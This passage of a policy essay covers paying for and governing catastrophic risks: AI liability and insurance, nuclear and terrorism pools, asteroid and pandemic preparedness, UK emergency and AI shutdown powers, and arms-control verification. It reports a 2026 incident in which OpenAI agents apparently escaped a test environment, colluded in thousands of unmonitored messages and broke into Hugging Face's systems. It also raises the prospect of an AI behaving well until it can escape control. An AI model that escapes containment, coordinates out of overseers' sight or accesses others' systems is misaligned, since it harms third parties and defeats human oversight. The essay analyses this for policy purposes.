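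The record of cyber insurance is discouraging too. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required little security from their customers, and reimbursed ransoms that may have financed further attacks. Trout expects catastrophe insurance to work differently, because insurers would have to pool their capital to offer it and so wouldn't undercut each other's safety conditions. That is plausible, and nuclear insurers do send engineers to inspect plants, but insurers would still need to know what to look for in an inspection.

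### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer imposed on everyone else.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The direct harm was small, so ordinary damages, which compensate only for actual harm, would not reflect how much worse a similar escape could be. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute.

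The size of the award depends on how common near misses are. Suppose the project in the example has a 1 in 10 chance of a small accident with the same cause as the catastrophe. An award of $50 billion would bring the expected damages up to the expected harm:

0.1 × $50 billion = $5 billion

That award would take everything the company owns. If the chance of a small accident were 1 in 100, the award would have to be $500 billion, which the company could not pay, and the judgment-proof problem would return. In general, near misses must be more common than the catastrophe by at least the ratio of the harm to the company's assets, which here is 100 to 1. Compulsory insurance would relax this condition by making more money available. Weil's full plan includes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for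 Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

Weil accepts that the scheme deters only catastrophes associated with smaller, more likely incidents. An AI system that behaved well until it could escape control for good would produce no lawsuits beforehand. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil answers that courts should award higher damages where preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. This is sensible in principle, but juries would have to estimate a relationship that specialists can't yet measure.

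Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also objects that such awards would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The paper adds that courts' estimates would vary widely from case to case, and that a developer might consider good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research.

### Nuclear power: a pool with a cap

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires US nuclear plant owners to buy insurance and to share the cost of accidents that exceed it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners pay premiums for $500 million of private cover against harm outside the plant. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that provides the cover, confirms that this limit applies to each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, up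 to about $166 million per reactor. The two layers total more than $16 billion. Owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to provide more.

The largest American nuclear accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Private insurance covered these, so reactor owners have never had to pay into the second layer. The Act has therefore compensated people after a modest accident but has not been tested by a large one.

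Under the second layer, the maximum charge is the same for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one, but each owner has a stake in how the others behave. According to Trout, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. The institute once got two senior utility executives dismissed by showing their board the warnings they had ignored. Trout's sources judge the institute very effective, but government regulators were inspecting the same plants, so it is hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to each.

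Critics call the cap a subsidy because others bear any harm above it. In one scenario that the US Treasury asked insurers to model, an attack on nuclear plants released radioactive material and caused more than $240 billion of losses, 15 times the size of the pool. Defenders reply that a utility with $5 billion in assets could not pay $240 billion anyway, so victims might get $5 billion without the Act, compared with up to $16 billion under it.

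Both sides are partly right because they compare the cap with different alternatives. The cap is a subsidy compared with making companies pay for all the harm they do, since it makes nuclear power cheaper than its full cost. But a high cap with compulsory insurance can make the industry pay more than it would under ordinary bankruptcy. A cap below the company's own assets would be a subsidy by either comparison. European countries have a smaller version under the Paris Convention, which *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes as layers of at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from member states jointly.

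An AI pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear one. Five developers with $50 billion each would cover only 5% of a $5 trillion loss, even if they pledged everything they owned. One faulty model could also harm thousands of businesses at once, as CSIS notes, whereas a reactor accident starts at a single known site.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout's other proposal is for the government to guarantee losses that no insurer or pool could cover. Developers would have to pay a fee for each large training run, based on its risk and the computing power used, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In Trout's example, a full fee would be $5 billion.

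This is the only one of the four repairs that could put a fee on extinction risk before any accident happens. The government couldn't compensate anyone after an extinction, as Trout acknowledges, so for that risk the fee works as a tax on danger rather than insurance.

A public agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be and survey experts on how likely it is. To encourage honest answers, it would score them with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If 30% choose "1 in 1,000" when the group had predicted 15%, they get a positive score based on log(30/15). People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others predict, so each person can expect the best score from giving their true view. A developer would still gain by understating its own risk, so the agency could leave out that developer's answers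 when setting the developer's fee.

Some of the money would go to safety research through a matching formula that favours projects several developers find useful. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets no public money. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which $12 million is public.

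An honest estimate of the danger can still be wrong. The two groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave probabilities of extinction from AI that differed eightfold, and a difference of that size would cut a $5 billion fee to $625 million. Still, basing the fee on even a rough estimate would improve on past practice. The federal government once guaranteed nuclear accident losses for a fee that depended on a plant's maximum power output, so running the plant more safely did not lower the owner's fee.

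### Terrorism insurance and hypothetical AI disasters

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, which requires insurers to offer this cover to businesses and shares the largest losses with them. The Treasury must first certify an attack as terrorism, and total insured losses must exceed $200 million. Each insurer then pays a deductible of 20% of its premiums from the previous year in the relevant lines of business, and the government pays 80% of the rest. If an insurer with $1 billion in premiums suffered $2 billion in losses, the bill would be:

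Insurer: $200 million + 20% of $1.8 billion = $560 million

Government: 80% of $1.8 billion = $1.44 billion

The programme covers losses only up to $100 billion a year. In its first two decades, the Treasury never certified an attack as an act of terrorism, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, so the government paid no claims.

Insurers pay no premium in advance for the federal share. According to CSIS, a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and others warns that the programme acts as a subsidy and has encouraged carelessness. Supporters reply that after smaller disasters the Treasury must recover much of its spending through surcharges on commercial policies, and that a government would end up helping the victims even without the programme. They also note that a healthy private market has grown up since 2002, but a subsidy could itself explain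 that growth.

The programme also produces information about possible losses, because every year the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them and the government. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes the same exercise for AI. The 2026 terrorism scenario is already close to that subject. In it, a hijacked cargo plane hits data centres in Virginia while a cyber attack shuts down a large cloud provider for up to a week.

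Small insurers are exempt, but at least 90% of the others respond. More than 700 took part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a similar exercise at Lloyd's of London in 2023. The whole terrorism programme costs only $4–7 million a year to run. Carpenter and colleagues expect an AI version to suggest countermeasures and to calm exaggerated fears, because professional underwriters would have to put figures on each scenario. An earlier paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), bases the combination of invented scenarios and underwriting on the theory that people otherwise infer future dangers only from past ones.

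The exercise estimates the harm in a given scenario but not the scenario's probability, so a government would still need forecasters to estimate that. If insurers put the damage from an AI disaster at $500 billion, the expected loss is $500 million at odds of 1 in 1,000 and $50 million at 1 in 10,000. Insurers are also best at estimating damage to property and business, and have no special expertise in the collapse of a state. Still, at this price the exercise would be worthwhile even if it improved only one or two decisions.

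The US terrorism insurance programme would not cover an AI accident. It pays for a cyber attack only if the Treasury certifies the attack as terrorism. FDD, an American think tank, told the Treasury in May 2026 that the programme doesn't suit cyber risk and proposed a separate federal scheme with its own trigger, cap and cost recovery (FDD 2026).

### What insurers and legislatures have done about AI

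Private insurers have mostly been reducing their exposure to AI risks. CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state commissioners approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover over an allegation alone. Some insurers only want the option to exclude AI claims. AIG, for instance, said it had no plans to use its exclusion.

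Many older insurance policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. The AIUC report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, found that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in this "silent" cover, which insurers have mostly not priced. AIUC sells AI insurance, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign.

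Specialist cover exists but is small. AIUC insures customers for up to $50 million if they pass its safety standard, with independent tests every quarter. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover by October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a copyright case that involved no catastrophe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that coverage limits in the billions are achievable by 2030. For catastrophes, it suggests government guarantees, a mutual insurer owned by developers, and bonds whose investors lose their money if a disaster happens. According to CSIS, the paper sketches a pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, which would cover less than 1% of the $5 trillion in the example.

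Legislatures have done little to make AI developers pay for catastrophes. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require developers to carry catastrophe insurance. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, although the European Union had already extended its product liability rules to software. Under a law Connecticut passed in 2026, companies can have licensed bodies verify their AI systems from July 2027 and use the results as evidence in court. A bill in Ohio would go further by presuming that a verified company isn't liable. CSIS favours such schemes, but its research received funding from Fathom, which developed the idea. If the verification is weak, these laws will reduce companies' incentive to be careful.

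### Too costly or too late

Developers object to paying for what other people do with their products. Meta made this argument against SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, and said the legal risk would discourage companies from releasing open models. The objection has some force, since a developer can't supervise everyone who downloads its model. But the developer decides whether to release a model that strangers can easily turn into a weapon, and nobody else can make that decision at a lower cost.

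Cost is a more serious problem for compulsory insurance. A law requiring $200 billion of cover today would demand more than 600 times what OpenAI could reportedly buy, so it would amount to a ban. Some people worried about AI would welcome a ban, but a legislature that intends one should enact it openly. A requirement that starts near the limits now available and rises as insurers learn to assess the risk would be more workable, although until then it would leave most of the losses from a catastrophe uninsured.

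Others think lawsuits come too late. The legal researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation is in place. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. The prospect of a lawsuit can also change a decision years before any trial, but only if executives expect the company to survive long enough to be sued and to have enough money to pay.

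The effectiveness of safety rules doesn't depend on a company's wealth, but Shavell notes that it is limited by what the regulator knows, and that a company that follows the rules pays nothing for the remaining risk. If rules cut the risk in the example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, the expected harm would still be $1 billion, and the developer's expected liability would be $10 million. A government with strict rules may still want a risk-based fee, which could charge the developer for the difference.

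## Stockpiles, monitoring and emergency powers

Fees and lawsuits can make a company more careful, but no company will search the sky for asteroids or fill a warehouse with masks for a pandemic that may be decades away. Governments have to pay for these protections. They also hold legal powers in reserve so that somebody can give orders when a disaster begins.

### Planetary defence

Finding dangerous asteroids and learning to deflect them is the clearest success so far. In 1998, NASA accepted a target from Congress to find, within ten years, 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, roughly the size that could cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers reached the target around 2010 and have now found about 95% of an estimated 900 to 1,000. None of those found has a significant chance of hitting Earth in the next hundred years.

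The survey showed that the danger over the next century is much smaller than anyone could previously assume, though it did not make an impact less likely. Parson gives an expected toll of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year. If almost all of that came from asteroids of this size, ruling out 95% of them leaves 50 to 500. NASA was spending only about $4 million a year on the search when Posner complained about it. If astronomers had found an asteroid on a collision course, governments would probably have had decades to act.

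In 2005 Congress set NASA the harder target of finding 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. NASA missed it, and by 2025 astronomers had found only about 11,000 of an estimated 25,000, or 44%. Congress had not funded a telescope designed to meet the target when it set it. NASA is now building one, the infrared space telescope NEO Surveyor, for at least $1.2 billion, and plans to launch it no earlier than September 2027. A 140-metre asteroid could destroy a city or a region, so this second survey matters more for ordinary disaster planning than for global catastrophe.

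NASA has also tested a way to deflect an asteroid. On 26 September 2022, its DART spacecraft flew into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Measurements from Earth showed that the impact shortened its orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by 33 minutes, give or take a minute. NASA had counted any change above 73 seconds as a success. Debris flying off the surface increased the push to about 3.6 times what the spacecraft alone would have given, though that factor is uncertain because it depends on the density of Dimorphos. The mission cost about $325 million.

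The impact changed the asteroid's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres a second, so a deflection needs years to take effect. For an asteroid orbiting the Sun, a push along its path shifts its later position by roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time. After ten years, or 316 million seconds, the shift would be:

3 × 0.0027 m/s × 316,000,000 s ≈ 2,600 km

The Earth's radius is about 6,400 km, so one such impact ten years ahead could fail to turn a direct hit into a miss, and would need to happen about 25 years ahead instead. An asteroid a kilometre across has about 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, and the same spacecraft would barely move it. Early detection is therefore worth more than keeping a spacecraft ready to launch.

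The monitoring network was tested in early 2025, when 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, briefly had an estimated 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further observations cut the estimate to almost zero within days. The main remaining gaps are the 5% of large asteroids not yet found and comets from the outer solar system, which may appear only months or a few years before they arrive. NASA's planetary defence budget has grown to between $200 million and $300 million a year, much of it for the new telescope.

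The asteroid programme's approach would be hard to repeat in most other programmes. Astronomers can count asteroids, so Congress could set a percentage to be found and check whether it had been reached. One agency could also do most of the work without changing how anybody lived.

### Pandemic stockpiles

Early detection matters in an epidemic because infections multiply. If they double every three days, doctors who notice an outbreak nine days sooner catch it at an eighth of the size. Laboratories can look for new pathogens by sequencing samples from patients, travellers and sewage. The British government launched a new strategy for this monitoring in July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office. Small outbreaks also keep officials in practice. In May they helped to evacuate more than 20 British nationals after hantavirus broke out on a ship, the MV Hondius.

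When COVID-19 struck, some stockpiles had run down and others had been built for the wrong disease. The US Strategic National Stockpile had handed out most of its respirator masks during the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and never fully replaced them. In early 2020 it held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought a severe pandemic might require. About 2,000 of its ventilators were unusable because a maintenance contract had lapsed.

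Britain's stockpile of equipment for an influenza pandemic held no gowns, although scientific advisers had recommended adding them in June 2019. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, found that from February to July 2020 the government paid £12.5 billion for protective equipment that would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices. The health department later wrote off £8.7 billion of the value of its purchases, partly because prices had fallen and some of the equipment was unsuitable.

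The extra £10 billion gives a rough test of whether a stockpile pays for itself. If £2.5 billion of equipment lasts five years, replacing it costs £500 million a year. On price alone, leaving out storage, it is worth having if the chance of such a pandemic is above:

£500 million / £10 billion = 5% a year

That is a fairly high chance, but the calculation leaves out the health workers the equipment would protect. Hospitals can also lower the cost by using the oldest stock first and replacing it, so that less expires.

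Governments would need different equipment for a pandemic that killed a large share of the people it infected. The priority would be keeping the people who run power stations, water works and food deliveries alive and willing to go to work. Ten million reusable respirators at an assumed £30 each would cost £300 million and could last for many years. This would be one of the cheaper precautions against a global catastrophe, but it would work only if somebody had planned beforehand who would get the respirators and how.

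### Paying for vaccines in advance

A government cannot stockpile a vaccine for an unknown disease, but it can pay for vaccine platforms, which are production methods that stay largely the same while scientists change the part that targets a particular pathogen. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. The first volunteer received a dose about nine weeks later. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the rest of the year.

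Governments shortened that wait with purchase commitments. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Such a promise gives a company a reason to build a factory before it knows whether the vaccine works. Suppose the factory costs $400 million and the vaccine has a 1 in 5 chance of success. The company breaks even only if a successful vaccine would earn it:

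$400 million / 0.2 = $2 billion

Without a commitment, the company may fear that governments will force the price down once it has a working vaccine. If so, it will wait for the trial results before it builds production capacity, and thousands of people may die in the meantime.

The economist Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues estimated in 2021 that enough extra factory capacity to make one more course of COVID-19 vaccine a year would bring benefits worth $576 to $989. Governments were then paying $6 to $40 a course. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that the vaccines prevented at least 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use.

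Despite that record, the US health department began in August 2025 to wind down 22 projects worth almost $500 million on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer had made. A government that stops funding a vaccine technology between pandemics may have to rebuild the factories and workforce for it during the next one.

### Food after a loss of sunlight

A food reserve could keep people alive if a nuclear war or a large asteroid or comet impact ruined harvests, but one big enough to feed everyone would be expensive. A person can live on about 0.6 kg of dry grain a day, so a year's supply for 8 billion people is about 1.75 billion tonnes. At an assumed price of $250 a tonne, that would cost about $440 billion before storage costs. The world normally holds about half that much grain. Buying the rest quickly would raise food prices and leave poor people hungry now, even though the famine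 may never happen.

A much cheaper option is to prepare to produce food with little sunlight. The engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce have proposed farming seaweed, building simple greenhouses and converting factories to make sugar from wood fibre. They have discussed a research and planning programme costing about $100 million, less than a thousandth of the cost of the grain. However, nobody has made food in these ways at close to the necessary scale, and people would need other food until production started. A modest grain reserve and tested plans for new food sources would be better than either alone.

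### British emergency powers

Stocks and factories are useful in a disaster only if someone has the authority to direct them. In Britain, the broadest such authority is Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. It defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or a war or act of terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. The King can then make emergency regulations through an Order in Council. If arranging an Order would cause serious delay, the prime minister or another senior minister can make the regulations alone.

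The regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can. Ministers can seize property with or without compensation, ban travel or other activities, suspend existing laws and prepare for the use of the armed forces. But they cannot conscript people, ban strikes, change criminal procedure or amend the Human Rights Act. Anyone who disobeys faces at most three months in prison and a fine.

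The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) describes a "triple lock" of three conditions for making emergency regulations. An emergency must have happened or be about to happen, the new powers must be necessary and urgent, and the regulations must be appropriate and proportionate. Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. They lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. If Parliament is away for more than five days, it must return.

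Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones lapse, so a government could keep its powers for a year if it made 13 sets and both Houses approved each one.

No government has ever used Part 2. Ministers prefer laws written for a particular problem, such as a fuel shortage, and during COVID-19 they relied mostly on public health law. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended considering Part 2 as a stopgap in the first weeks of a pandemic, until Parliament can pass a specific law with its own safeguards. The government asked for outside views between July and October 2026, specifically including whether the triple lock is still appropriate, and must report by March 2027.

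The Inquiry's proposal is sensible because Part 2, though its powers look frightening, requires a vote in Parliament within days. The public health law that ministers used in 2020 allowed them to bring restrictions into force immediately and get Parliament's approval weeks later.

### Exercises

Rehearsing an emergency plan can expose gaps in it. In September and October 2025, the British government rehearsed its response to a pandemic in Exercise PEGASUS, which had three main days. An official told a House of Lords committee that all 38 local resilience forums took part. These are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies in England and Wales.

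The findings helped shape the pandemic strategy of March 2026, but the government planned to publish its full report only in winter 2026, more than a year after the exercise. The delay is worrying given the response to Exercise Cygnus, which showed in 2016 that Britain could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic. When COVID-19 arrived, officials had still not carried out most of that exercise's 22 recommendations.

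The next big test is a home defence exercise in 2027, Operation ALBISTON SHADOW. Defence Online reports that ministers and hundreds of officials will spend several days responding to hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and hacking. Officials are also rewriting the "War Books", the secret plans for a direct threat to the country, which they last updated in 2004. Most public services now depend on computer systems that the old plans could not have covered. The exercise would be a good opportunity to include an attack by AI agents, because ministers would have to decide who can order a shutdown before a real attack requires one.

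### The American disaster agency

The United States relies on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate help when a disaster overwhelms a state. In a May 2026 letter, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee warned that FEMA had lost more than 5,000 employees since January 2025 and that nearly half of its 38 top posts were vacant. CBS News' *Top FEMA official Bob Fenton says "we're ready for hurricane season"* (2026) describes the letter and the agency's reply. Congress's auditors had found that only 12% of FEMA's incident management staff were available at the start of the 2025 hurricane season. Acting head Bob Fenton put the figure at just over 30% in May 2026 and said 30–40% was normal.

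Fenton also said that government shutdowns had closed FEMA for more than 100 days in 2026 and affected the country's readiness. In April FEMA's disaster fund fell below $3 billion, and the agency had to limit spending to urgent needs. It has since begun hiring again and has brought back about 200 disaster workers it had dismissed.

In May, a council that Trump appointed proposed larger changes. CBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role* (2026) reports that states would take on far more responsibility for preparation, response and recovery. States would qualify for federal help based on fixed measurements of a disaster, and would receive money within 30 days instead of claiming it back after the work. The council dropped an earlier idea of halving FEMA's workforce. Most of its proposals need new laws.

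This could be an improvement for small disasters, since a state that pays for its own floods has a stronger reason to build defences, and faster payments would help everyone. The largest disasters are different. After a hurricane, states that the storm missed send crews and supplies, but a severe pandemic or a nuclear war might leave no state with help to spare. Most states must also balance their budgets each year, so they couldn't borrow to cover a collapse in tax revenue. An agency that struggles to staff an ordinary hurricane season could not carry out the civilian survival strategy that the 2022 Act on global catastrophic risk requires.

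### Who may switch off an AI system?

British ministers may already have the power to shut down a dangerous AI system. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, serious disruption of energy, money, communications or health services can count as an emergency, in which ministers can ban an activity or seize property. These powers seem to cover an order to close a data centre, but no court has considered such an order, and ministers would have to draft the regulations during the emergency. The data centre might also have no safe way to stop one AI system without cutting off the hospitals and banks that use the same building.

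The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted a more specific power, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), with support from Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. The full text is in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the record of a Commons debate on 16 June.

| | Civil Contingencies Act (in force) | Sobel's clause (proposed) |
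|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The King in Council, or a senior minister if waiting would cause serious delay | The Secretary of State |
| Trigger | An emergency that has begun or is about to begin, with an urgent need for new powers | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has helped to compromise a network and that this poses a catastrophic risk |
| Who must hear of it | Parliament, as soon as reasonably practicable | Parliament, within seven days, with the reasons |
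| When it ends | After seven days before Parliament without approval from both Houses, and after 30 days in any case | No fixed limit; the data centre must report on the incident and fix the cause before it restarts |

The most useful part of Sobel's clause is the preparation it requires, because without it a minister could lawfully order a shutdown that nobody could carry out. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular drills.

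The government rejected the idea in September, after the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), a spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people misusing them elsewhere. This is true of models that run in other countries, as most of the leading ones do, but it is a poor argument against stopping a system in a British data centre that is damaging British networks. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* makes the more useful point that Britain also needs to depend less on foreign technology.

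Ministers have chosen to seek information first. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government proposed an amendment to the same bill that would help it find out how AI cyber security incidents happen. Secondary legislation would later set out the details. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. A company with no staff or assets in Britain could probably ignore a demand for inspection or testing.

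In the United States, a 1934 communications law lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. It is unclear whether this power covers a data centre running an AI system.

### Detection and notice in 2026

A shutdown order is useful only if somebody knows which system to shut down. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

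Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that in the days before the attack, around 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged 70,000 messages and files, and no one noticed. About 700 of the agents then took part in the attack. Anthropic later checked its own agents and found comparable incidents.

A minister with Sobel's power could not have stopped this attack, because nobody had yet connected it to OpenAI's agents. A 72-hour reporting deadline, such as those in New York and Illinois, helps little if it starts only when the developer discovers what happened, and almost all of the delay here came before that point. Only developers can see what their agents are doing from minute to minute, so they would have to monitor the agents constantly and stop them automatically when something looks wrong.

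The second test was whether an affected government learned of a problem in time. Australia received late notice of an AI incident involving the online portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. Officials can't check a system for damage, warn its users or close it until they know something has happened. Under the American reporting laws, incident reports go to the developer's regulators, so a foreign government may not be told. A better rule would require the developer to warn the owner of an affected system as soon as it has good reason to suspect a breach, and to send a full explanation later. When the owner is another state, the warning also needs a recognised channel between governments.

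Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, drew a similar conclusion about prevention, saying that testing models is "good but clearly insufficient" and that countries must strengthen their defences (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). Better defences work even when the attacker is unknown.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

Emergency powers tempt governments to use them too readily, and sometimes for good reasons. Suppose that closing a data centre for a day costs £200 million, and that a real attack would do £20 billion of damage. The order is worth giving if the chance that the attack is real is above:

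£200 million / £20 billion = 1%

A careful minister who followed this rule could be wrong 99 times out of 100 when the evidence was just strong enough to act. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell an honest false alarm from an abuse. A government that wanted to silence critics could close the data centre that hosted their websites and claim it had suspected an AI attack. Governments already do something similar with the internet. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 deliberate shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024.

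Emergency powers can also long outlast the reason for them. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date. It withdrew that law in June, but the government later declared new states of emergency, first over the pandemic and then over the war in Ukraine. In the United States, the national emergency President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force because presidents have renewed it every year. Congress can vote to end an emergency early, but it needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a presidential veto.

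The British law is much safer because its powers end unless Parliament votes for them, whereas the American powers continue for as long as the president wants unless Congress can overcome a veto. A legislature designing an AI shutdown power should copy the British law in this respect. Sobel's clause does so only in part. The minister must explain the order to Parliament and try to arrange a debate, but Parliament would have no vote that could end the shutdown. The clause mentions companies' right to go to the High Court, which could also order compensation, only for the powers used to enforce the rules on data centres. Both gaps would be easy to close by making every shutdown order lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves it and by extending the right to go to court to all such orders.

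The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended similar limits for public health emergencies. Parliament would normally vote before wide-ranging powers took effect. If ministers could not wait for a vote, their regulations would expire, typically within two months, and ministers would report to Parliament every two months on how they were using their powers. The UK Government agreed that expiry dates and regular reports can be useful, but left the choice of procedure to the government in office at the time. That government would then decide during a crisis how closely Parliament may supervise it, when it has the most reason to avoid supervision.

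## Agreements between states

A British minister may be able to close a data centre in Manchester but not one in Texas or Shenzhen, and no emergency law can keep out a virus or the smoke from another country's nuclear war. Governments therefore need each other's help, but the kind of help varies from risk to risk. The economist Scott Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, sorts global public goods by whose effort decides the result:

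| Type | Success depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The most capable state or small group | Deflecting an asteroid |
| Weakest link | The state that does least | Eradicating a disease |
| Aggregate effort | Everyone's efforts added together | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
| Mutual restraint | Every capable state holding back | Not building or testing a weapon |
| Coordination | States choosing the same standard | Keeping international time |

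Deflecting an asteroid needs little agreement between states, because one country can pay for the spacecraft and fly it. The main dispute would be over consent, since a push that is too weak could move the impact from one country to another.

A contagious disease can return from any country that fails to stop it, so rich countries gain by paying for vaccines and laboratories in poor ones. Smallpox eradication worked this way. After the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977, every country could stop vaccinating.

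Each country is tempted to leave emissions cuts to the others. Agreements on common standards, such as those for timekeeping, are much easier because no country gains by using a different standard from everyone else. Agreements on mutual restraint are often the hardest, since a state may gain most by breaking its promise while its rivals keep theirs.

### When inspection changes the outcome

Suppose two rival states, A and B, can each hold back from a dangerous technology or race to build it. The scores below are invented, and A's score is listed first.

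| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each score one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. Each gets 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1999) notes that cooperation fails when states play it only once, with no authority above them.

Now suppose both states promise restraint, and inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat early enough for the other state to start racing too. A state that cheats can expect:

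4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d

Cheating is worth less on average than the 3 points for keeping the promise if d, the chance of detection, is above one third. Inspectors can therefore miss many violations and still make cheating the worse choice. But if winning the race were worth 10 points instead of 4, d would have to be above 78%. Detection also has to come before the weapon is finished, or it won't change these payoffs.

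Even with inspections, a government that expects the other to race whatever happens still does better by racing. For both to hold back, each must therefore also believe that the other wants the agreement.

### What agreements have achieved

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best example of a treaty on aggregate effort. Catherine Rhodes and Luke Kemp's chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk* largely attributes its success to its enforcement mechanism and its limits on trading these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Refusing to trade mainly hurt the outsider, whereas retaliating by releasing more of the chemicals would have harmed members too. It also helped that manufacturers found affordable substitutes and rich countries helped poor ones with the cost.

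Nuclear treaties show how much verification determines what states will sign. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where outsiders could detect them. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Detection has since improved, and the monitoring network for the 1996 treaty banning all tests detected all six of North Korea's. That treaty still isn't in force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

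Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors checked that the two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The later New START treaty capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspectors can show whether a state is complying but can't make it stay in a treaty. Even so, the world's arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, though the end of the Cold War explains much of the decline.

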